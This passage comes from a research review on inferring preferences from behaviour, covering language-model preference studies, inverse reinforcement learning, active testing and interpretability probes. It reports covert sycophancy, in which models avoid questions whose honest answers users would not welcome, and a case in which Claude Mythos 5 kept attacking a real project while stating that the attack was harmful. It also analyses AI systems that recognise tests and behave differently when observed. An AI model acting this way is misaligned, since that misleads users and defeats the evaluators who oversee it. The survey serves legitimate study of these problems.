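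Wang and colleagues call this an aversion to tedium, but it could also be a tendency to avoid mistakes, because all the tedious tasks have right answers and none of the creative ones do. Each extra temperature is another chance to get one wrong, so a model that avoids mistakes would also pick the shorter list. It would have less reason to avoid writing extra metaphors.

The researchers also had every model write 20 essays on topics of its choice. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". Memory was the most common topic, with 38 essays, followed by attention with 28. To test whether models would choose such topics over useful work, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B turn essays into questions like those people post on Quora. One essay on fungi became a casual question about what makes fungi so special. The researchers mixed 20 of these "leisure" questions with 180 real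 ones. Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions highest, often by hundreds of points. All 20 models ranked requests for recommendations and ethical judgements well below average.

This is surprising in programs that companies train to be useful, and Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that some preferences arise without anyone intending them. But people wrote the 180 real questions and a language model wrote the leisure ones, so the models may have been responding to how the questions were written as well as to their topic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some feature correlated with their labels could explain a preference.

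They had the models label 514 questions by 15 features, then estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The last column of the table converts the points into how often the models would choose a question with the feature over an otherwise similar question without it.

| Feature of the question | Effect in points | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| It is obscene | −463 | 7% |
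| The person asking would probably not welcome an honest answer | −310 | 14% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |

The pattern in the second row, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy, held for all 20 models. They suggest that newer models, instead of flattering users as earlier ones did, avoid saying anything when the truth would be unflattering. A model tended to avoid questions it had labelled as uncomfortable, even if other models had labelled them differently. But the models in this experiment could always answer another question instead. A model that is asked only one question doesn't have that option and may answer honestly.

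### Preferences as dispositions

Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models experience anything. They therefore set aside the first-person questions of section 7. By this definition, a model that reliably picks short sorting tasks prefers them, and an observer can be wrong about the preference only by misjudging what the model would pick.

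They depart slightly from their own definition. Llama 3.3's tendency to pick the first option is also a stable disposition, but they remove it before reporting what the model prefers. Like Bernheim and Rangel, who left out some human choices, they have to judge which influences on a choice express a preference and which come only from how the options happen to be presented.

When they measure coherence, Wang and colleagues do the opposite and count all cycles in the raw choices, including those that position bias produced. They confirm Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models have fewer circular preferences, but when they leave out the models with the strongest bias, the trend is weaker for the questions and could be due to chance for the professional tasks. They prefer the full results because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable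 for predicting what a model will do, but less so for learning which tasks it prefers, because a strong position bias can hide a perfectly consistent ranking.

Anthropic has published similar tests in the system cards (technical reports) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. According to Wang and colleagues, these tests cover only Anthropic's models and five characteristics of a task: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it gives the model.

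### Principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares what models say they prefer with what they choose. It pairs each of 23 general questions with several concrete choices. It measures how often a model endorses a principle across ten wordings of the general question, how often the model's concrete choices agree with that principle, and the difference between the two shares. If a model endorses a principle in nine of the ten wordings but follows it in half the concrete cases, the difference is 0.4. The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

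Some of these differences are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would steer a car into one pedestrian to save five others, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation, but someone can accept sacrificing one person and still refuse to sacrifice two. They also asked whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is a question about human behaviour. GPT-4.1 said yes. When told to answer as Peter, it chose the better-looking partner, and when told to answer as Kate, it chose the richer one. These choices show how the model portrays men and women, and perhaps nothing about its own preferences.

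The model explained Kate's choice by saying that she would value compatibility. It didn't mention that she was a woman, although only the characters' gender had changed. The shoppers who picked the stockings on the right also explained their choice without mentioning what had influenced it.

Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because they could not tell which principles it favoured. It gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, even though they had told it to pick a side.

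### Letting the model say "it depends"

Neutral answers make a large difference to the result. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues' *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, for each of 24 models. The researchers got the stated ranking by asking the model to compare the values in pairs, and the revealed ranking from its choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas, which were hypothetical, like those of Gu and colleagues. They then computed the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

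When the models had to choose one option every time, the correlation varied widely from model to model. Mahajan and colleagues then allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends" in the comparisons of values, though not in the dilemmas, and ignored these answers when computing the ranking. The correlation rose for most models, including Llama 3.1 405B, where it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. If a model is indifferent between privacy and creativity, forcing it to choose produces an arbitrary answer, and the ranking then includes a preference that the model doesn't have.

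The researchers then allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well. Many models gave them so often that few decisive choices remained, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. The same model can therefore appear to follow its stated values closely or to ignore them, depending on which answers it may give. Forced choice also can't show that a model is neutral, because every answer counts as a preference.

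However, a model that answers "it depends" may still have preferences. It may put privacy first in a medical case and truthfulness first in a courtroom. A single ranking of values can't represent that pattern, even if the model always follows it.

### What a mistaken diagnosis costs

A ranking doesn't show how much more one thing matters than another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated this for medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave four models descriptions of patients who might have a condition such as diabetes or structural heart disease. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. The researchers needed this estimate because the same choice implies different preferences if the beliefs behind it differ,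 as with the retired man's view of whether the square was open.

Let p be that probability, and let the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral be c₁, c₂ and c₃. The expected costs are then

diagnosing: (1 − p) × c₁,

ruling out: p × c₂,

deferring: c₃.

Yamin and colleagues assumed that the model chose by a softmax rule, which makes lower-cost options more likely, and looked for the costs that made its decisions most probable. As usual, the decisions determine only the ratios between the costs.

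They also asked the models to state the ratios. Suppose a model says that missing an illness is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If it can't defer, it should diagnose the illness whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. If it instead rules the illness out until p reaches 20%, it is treating a missed illness as only four times as bad, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. The models tended to exaggerate their ratios in this way. The table shows how often a model's decisions were the best ones under the ratios it reported and under those the researchers fitted.

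| Model | Costs it reported for the task in general | Costs it reported for the particular patient | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

The fitted costs had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match these same decisions. With so few numbers to adjust, this can't explain a gap as wide as GPT-5's with minimal reasoning, but it might explain Llama 4 Scout's one-point gap. A good fit also doesn't always mean that a model weighed the costs carefully. In some tasks, models deferred for almost every patient, and a very low cost of deferring is enough to reproduce that.

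The fitted costs were not stable either. When the researchers put a model's own probability estimate into the prompt, its decisions fitted a set of costs better, in 85 to 100% of cases, but the costs were different. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen, although the only addition to the prompt was their own estimate. When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and they sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

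Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used similar methods to infer how models balance honesty against kindness. In one scenario, a guest thinks a cake deserves one star, and the person who baked it asks how it tasted. The model picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The researchers assumed that a reply's value is a weighted sum of how informative it is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance between those two aims that the speaker wants to be seen striking. They inferred the weights from the models' choices.

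Models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information than to the listener's feelings. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted these weights in the expected direction, and more than they did in human volunteers. An observer who infers such weights is therefore describing the model together with its instructions.

### The belief-action gap

Language models can also be *agents*, which act repeatedly and see the results. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to such an agent. They used GPT-OSS-20B, which had sometimes fetched a useless key in a similar task in Arghal and colleagues' experiment. On a nine-by-nine grid, the model had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, it saw the map, reasoned in writing and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers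 recorded 200 runs, with 3,194 decisions in total.

They inferred a value g for each state by assuming that the model makes a softmax choice among the four moves, based on the value of the state each move leads to. As in section 4, g is a weighted sum of features. Here the features are the model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes internally in that state. Because the method models only one step ahead, g combines what a state is worth in itself with the worth of what it leads to, so a high value for the key's square would not show whether getting the key is a goal in itself or only a means to one.

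Okcu and colleagues tested the inferred values on states they hadn't used to fit them. The values predicted 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning and 29.2% of those it made when it had to answer at once. Guessing would have got about 25% right. In a separate test on a map with four rooms, the same method predicted 45.4% of the model's own moves, but 96.0% when the researchers replaced those moves with the best possible ones. The activations therefore contained enough information to tell good moves from bad ones, and the method's accuracy was modest because the model's behaviour didn't follow any values of this kind very closely.

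An agent may also make a poor move because it is mistaken about where it is. To allow for this, Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its activations. They define the *belief-action gap* as

the expected value of the best move − the expected value of the move it made,

where both expectations use the estimated beliefs. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to being on one square and 0.3 to being on another. Going up would lead to a value of 2 from the first square and 0 from the second, and going right would lead to 1 and 3.

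up: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

right: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6

If the model goes up, the gap is 0.2. Going up may turn out well, but it is the wrong choice given these beliefs and values.

The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it. But the researchers could read the model's position from its activations less accurately after it had reasoned, so a clearer internal representation of the map doesn't seem to explain why its choices improved.

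In three decisions, the model tried to move into a blocked square, although it answered correctly when the researchers asked whether that direction was blocked. An observer who assumes that actors want whatever their choices bring about would have to conclude that the model wanted to stay where it was. The usual alternative, that the actor was misinformed, doesn't fit the model's answers. Okcu and colleagues suggest that the information was available but did not determine the action. However, there were only three cases, and the researchers asked in a separate run, so the question may have brought out something that the model hadn't used when it moved.

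They found more evidence of this kind by interrupting the model's reasoning and making it choose on the spot. In 161 cases, its preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one between two interruptions. In 66 of these, it still answered all six questions about its situation correctly. The choice was also easy to change. The researchers inserted a sentence declaring the model's second choice correct. If the model had so far assigned a probability below 70% to the move it would eventually make, it switched every time. Even at 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6%.

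So a choice can come from the actor's values, from a false belief, or from a failure to turn accurate beliefs and settled values into the right action. People fail in this last way too, as when someone who knows the way home takes the road to work. But the observer can't use the belief-action gap to find out what a model really values, because Okcu and colleagues inferred the values from the model's moves. They describe the result as an inferred preference structure, not the model's true value function.

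In an October 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*) describe a much more serious mismatch. They replayed in simulation a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. As they added evidence that the target was a real person, the model more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm, but its attack rate did not fall.

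### Unstable preferences or poor measurements?

One reading of these results is that models have few settled preferences and produce whatever answer or choice suits the prompt. This would explain why a number the model had supplied itself changed how heavily it seemed to weigh medical errors, and why one sentence could redirect an agent on a map. It would also explain what happened when Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of values and had it choose in the dilemmas again. Few models followed their rankings more closely, many followed them less closely, and the Claude models consistently got worse. A model that had been acting on those values should not follow them less closely when reminded of them. But a list of 16 values may just be hard to apply. Mahajan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which similar instructions improved agreement by about 23% with three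 values but only about 4% with six.

The other interpretation is that the preferences are stable but the measurements are poor. Position bias can reverse an apparent preference, forced choices can make a model seem to have preferences it lacks, and a general question may not be about the same thing as the concrete case meant to test it. If so, better methods should narrow the gap, and some have. The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose to about 0.7 without any change to the model. After Wang and colleagues removed position bias, different models ranked the types of question in much the same order, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79. Random noise would not produce such agreement, but similar training could, even if no single model were consistent across situations.

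The correlation collapsed when models could give neutral answers everywhere. This may mean that the models have no fixed ranking of values, or only that too few decisive choices were left to measure one. Mahajan and colleagues could not tell which, because they discarded the neutral answers. An observer would have to study what those neutral answers depend on. If a model always puts privacy first in medical cases, then "it depends" describes a stable preference, but if its choice changes when only the wording does, there may be no preference to find.

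A model can also state stable preferences that have no effect on what it does. Wang and colleagues cite Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried to use models' preferences to get them to work harder and found no reliable effect. A model may also have settled habits that differ between settings. The models that wrote such similar essays behaved quite differently when Wang and colleagues gave them free time with a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. An observer who had read only their essays would have expected both to reflect on memory and attention.

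## What evidence beyond passive watching brings the observer closer to the actor's own attitudes?

The neighbour has watched the woman walk past the bakery for a month, and he would learn little from watching for another. He would learn more by offering her a free pastry. If she ate it happily, he could stop thinking that she dislikes what the bakery sells. An observer can also ask the actor questions, let the actor teach, or look inside the actor if it is a machine. This evidence settles some questions that watching leaves open, but interpreting it requires further assumptions.

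### Choosing the circumstances

The example of the retired man's impatient brother showed that a second, sufficiently different situation can rule out some reward functions, but not every change of situation helps. Suppose the observer thinks the square's potential h is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 3, and the town council is willing to close either the shop or the square. With the shop closed, the man would walk on 78% of afternoons under all three reward functions, so even a thousand afternoons of observation would leave each probability at one third. With the square closed, he would set out on 33%, 55% or 88% of afternoons, depending on h. If he set out on 7 afternoons out of 20, the observer would be more than 80% sure that h is 0 and could practically rule out 3.

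Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *active IRL*, the observer chooses the actor's next environment from a list. The actor has the same rewards in every environment. After each round, the observer re-estimates how much weight the actor gives to each feature.

To choose well, the observer must work out how much each environment could still reveal. Let v be any combination of changes to the weights. For each environment P, the observer computes a matrix H(P) that records how strongly the actor's policy there would respond to such changes. If the policy would not respond at all, as with the square's potential when only the shop closes, no number of runs in that environment will help. Let Hₖ be the sum of these matrices over the k rounds so far. The information gain of P is then

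g(P) = the largest value of vᵀH(P)v / vᵀHₖv, over all v that the listed environments can reveal.

This number is large if behaviour in P depends on something that earlier rounds have barely tested. The algorithm begins by going through all the environments in turn, because its early estimates are too poor to guide a choice. After this warm-up it always picks the environment with the largest estimated gain. (The experiments used a close variant of this measure.)

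Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the reward a planner would lose by relying on the inferred rewards. With n rounds of m runs each, the worst loss in any listed environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(nm), as long as m is not too large. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. In an environment that is not on the list, the planner can lose more, and no amount of observation in the listed environments removes this extra loss. For example, an observer who may close only the shop will never find out what the man would do during roadworks.

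The method was tested on simulated actors in 100 random mazes with three goals of different worth. Without the warm-up, the algorithm did as well in 20 runs as taking the mazes in turn did in 100. With a warm-up that used a third of the runs, it caught up after about 60, so the warm-up, which the proof requires, seems wasteful in practice. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. When such a maze was otherwise open, the actor wandered at random, which showed that it did not prefer any ordinary square to another.

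In another test, the observer learned from 100 runs in a varied set of ten environments and then faced 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was 0.126 when the observer chose among the ten without a warm-up, 0.196 when it took them in turn, and 0.244 when it stayed in one. When the ten environments were all equivalent, choosing among them did not help.

The simulated actors followed the behavioural model that the observer assumed, including its noise scale. If the model is wrong, some error remains, and it depends on how far the actor is from ideal. New environments also can't distinguish the man who likes the café from the one who hates it and seeks the worst outcome.

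### Asking, comparing and correcting

Instead of relying on the roadworks, the observer could ask the retired man whether he would rather be at the square and about to enter the café, or at home and about to stay in. His afternoons never offer him that choice, because he is always in one place or the other. If he answers by softmax choice, he will pick the café with a probability of 90% when h is 0, 77% when h is 1 and 31% when h is 3.

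Shaping cancels out along a run, except for the potential of the state where the run starts. Comparing runs with different starts can therefore reveal the potential, while comparing runs with the same start can't. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that comparisons between any two runs leave strictly fewer reward functions possible than demonstrations or corrections do, because those rank only runs that start in the same state.

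Even a full set of comparisons does not say where zero is. The man may like all these afternoons or dislike them all.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares sources of data by which reward functions each fails to separate. Two sources used together leave only the reward functions that fit both. The paper also proves that no calculation can remove an ambiguity already present in its data, so a cleverer program for analysing the man's walks will not reveal what h is.

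People reveal what they want in many other ways, for instance by pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such behaviour as a choice from a set of options. The observer has to specify what the options were and which robot behaviour each option stands for. If ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, and r gives the total reward of a behaviour, then

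P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options c′. This is softmax choice again, but now the options can be words or gestures.

| What the person does | What the options were | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | The two routes | The chosen route is better than the other. |
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | The route is better than the alternatives. |
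| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping here is better than what the robot was about to do. |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Everything the person might have said | Routes that miss the rug are better, on average, than those that fit other instructions. |
| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Every state the house could be in | The person had a reason to walk round the carpet. |

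If the pieces of evidence are independent given the actor's rewards, the observer multiplies their probabilities and applies Bayes' rule. The observer can also compute which kind of evidence to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were most informative when the observer knew little, and comparisons became more useful later.

The same approach can cover new kinds of feedback. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person can correct a robot by changing the scene around it instead of its movement. But Jeon and colleagues warn that the observer may be wrong about the person's options, which it can't see. For example, if someone leaves a robot running because they don't know where the off switch is, the observer may wrongly infer that they approve of what the robot is doing.

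*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, using a separate formula for each. In the formula for stops, for example, a supervisor is more likely to stop a run the more reward it has already missed. The table shows how well a program trained on the inferred rewards performed when scored by the true rewards. A score of 0 means it did no better than acting at random, and 100 means it matched a program trained on the true rewards.

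| Task | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Ratings only | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 100 |
| Grid with few rewards | 80 | 95 | 59 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 95 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 48 | 116 | 57 | 94 |

Part of the gain on the grids came from having more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total constant, one informative kind of feedback often did better on the grids than a little of each kind. Combining kinds of feedback also protects against some false assumptions. On the first two grids, the combined method kept at least 90% of its score when the observer misjudged how people compare, rate or stop. But when the observer underestimated the noise in demonstrations, the score fell to between 38% and 50% of its earlier value, so the additional evidence did not make up for that error in the behavioural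 model.

All of this feedback was simulated, whereas real people can be mistaken about their motives, as the shoppers with the stockings were. Baur and colleagues also measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards, which combining the evidence usually reduced. But their measure ignores shaping, scale and constants, so even a perfect result would not show whether the retired man enjoys his walk.

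### Actors who teach

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may act differently than she would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. Both players receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it is. This gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither is a goal of the game.

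In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she is making what she likes best would learn only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is a gain of 4.1.

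Over both rounds, making two staples leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. She should make two staples only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.45, two paperclips only if it is above 51/92, or about 0.55, and one of each in between. An observer who took making one of each for ordinary behaviour would conclude that she values the two exactly equally, when she may have a mild preference.

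Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared teaching with expert performance on a simulated grid, using 500 random reward functions. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. A demonstrator who chose a path to inform the robot visited other good areas too. From these demonstrations, the robot inferred the rewards more accurately and lost less reward when it acted alone, even though its program still assumed that it was watching an expert. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to larger problems and to people who don't act perfectly rationally. The simulated person in that study also taught, and the robot earned more reward for the person when it interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

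Real people also change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a demonstrator who imagines what an observer would infer from each run j and favours the runs that point to the true reward function R:

P(j | R, showing) ∝ P(R | j)^α.

Here P(R | j) is the probability that Bayesian IRL would assign to R given j, and α measures how strongly the demonstrator favours informative runs. Suppose the woman wants the neighbour to know that she is going to the library, one block east and two north. She will walk three blocks whether she starts east or north. After one step east he would be 38% sure that she was going there, but after one step north he would be 82% sure, so she will probably start north.

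In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. On trials where one approach to the goal was more revealing, people whose bonus depended on a partner took it an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the others.

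In the second, 58 people crossed a grid on which tiles of some colours cost points. People who were showing made detours over several harmless colours. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those only doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm, though not designed for teaching, inferred the rewards more accurately from the showing than from the doing.

However, Ho and colleagues had helped the algorithm by ruling out values above 0 for the coloured tiles. Without that limit, it might have inferred that people who paced back and forth over a harmless tile liked being there. Demonstrations are most useful when the observer knows they are meant to teach.

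### Actors who know when someone is watching

Being watched can also make an actor conceal what it wants. Suppose the woman has noticed the neighbour at his window and walks past the bakery because she doesn't want him to see her buying pastries. She goes in when he is away. Watching from the window for another month would only make him more confident in his mistaken belief that she doesn't want pastries.

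*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses this problem for tests of AI systems. Its theorem assumes that the observer sees behaviour only in a finite set of situations, that the actor's policy may depend on clues about whether it is being tested, and that at least two possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation but to different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test limited to the tested situations can show which of those objectives the actor has.

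Because the policies agree on everything the test covers, any given test record has the same probability under each of them, so no rule for judging the records can tell the policies apart better than chance.

The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem matters only as far as that assumption is plausible. It is much more plausible when the actor can recognise a test, because the actor can then behave well in the test and differently in a situation that looks much the same to the observer. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and says that tests are still useful for finding bad behaviour.

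He also derives a limit on how much an actor can change its behaviour. Suppose tests and ordinary use are equally likely, and let I be the information that the actor's clues carry about which of them it is in, measured with natural logarithms. Then, for any action,

the difference between its probability in tests and in ordinary use ≤ √(2I).

If the actor's only clue that it is being tested is right 60% of the time, I is 0.02 and the probability of an action can differ by at most 0.20 between tests and ordinary use. If the clue is right 90% of the time, I is 0.37 and the limit is 0.86. An observer can therefore make concealment harder by making tests resemble ordinary use. This can conflict with active IRL, which gains information from unusual environments, because a maze with no path to any goal strongly suggests a test. Even when an actor has no clue and behaves the same everywhere, its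 reason could be any of those that fit its behaviour.

### Looking inside the actor

An observer who doesn't trust a machine's behaviour can examine the computation that produces it. Arghal and colleagues did this with the language model that sometimes fetched a useless key. They trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts something from a model's activations, to predict what was on each square of the grid. It was right about 70% of the time and usually placed the model and the target within two squares of their true positions.

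They then computed the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded one. Some of these matches may be luck, because two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid. Still, the result suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal, a distinction an observer couldn't make from behaviour alone.

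Another probe tested for plans by predicting the model's moves from its activations. It predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% using activations from before reasoning. For sequences of five or more moves, it was more accurate with the activations from before reasoning, although accuracy was low (7% for five moves).

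A decoded map shows where the model represents the target, but not whether reaching the target is the model's goal or whether the model uses the map to choose its moves. To test whether the model uses the map, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid on which the model or the target stood elsewhere. A language model processes text in a series of *layers*. Replacing the activations of a single layer, at the points in the text where the probe had read the map, did not change the moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations of all the layers at once, either where the text described the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing them where the text described the grid comes close to giving the model a different grid. Arghal and colleagues regard the causal link between the map and the moves as an open question.

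A system can contain information that doesn't influence its behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can decode the kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe was best at reading a language model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise at layer 8. Changing the activations there did not affect the model's behaviour, and changes began to have an effect only near layer 36. The study tested one model on 28 base conversations, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) had a similar result. It compared features that only the probe relied on with features that also affected the model's output. Removing the second kind reversed the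 output much more often.

Probes can miss causes as well. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. Swapping some activations in the middle layers changed the model's answer, although a probe could hardly read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could easily read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer.

An observer who wants to know what drives a language model's choice has to change the model's activations and see whether the choice changes. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this for preferences in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, used its choices to score its preference for each task, and trained a probe to predict the scores from the activations. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The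 researchers then shifted the activations for one task along this direction and those for the other task the opposite way. From one end of the range of shifts to the other, the probability that the model chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. Shifts of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

The direction also followed changes in what the model preferred. Harmless tasks normally scored higher along it than harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. A probe trained on another program's representation of the same text did not show this reversal, so the direction seems to reflect more than the content of a task. It is also partly specific to the character the model is playing, which makes it hard to say whose preference the observer has found.

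This is much better evidence about what can change the model's choices than the choices alone, but finding the right place to intervene is not simple. The probe's predictions generalised most widely at layer 32, while interventions had the largest effect at layer 23. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, in every model tested, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

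The observer still has to interpret the direction. Gilg and colleagues call it a preference because they trained the probe on the model's choices and because changing the direction affects those choices. But if a model always chose the task it liked least, like the man who seeks misery, a probe trained on its choices would find a direction that represented dislike, and pushing a task along that direction would make the model choose that task more often.
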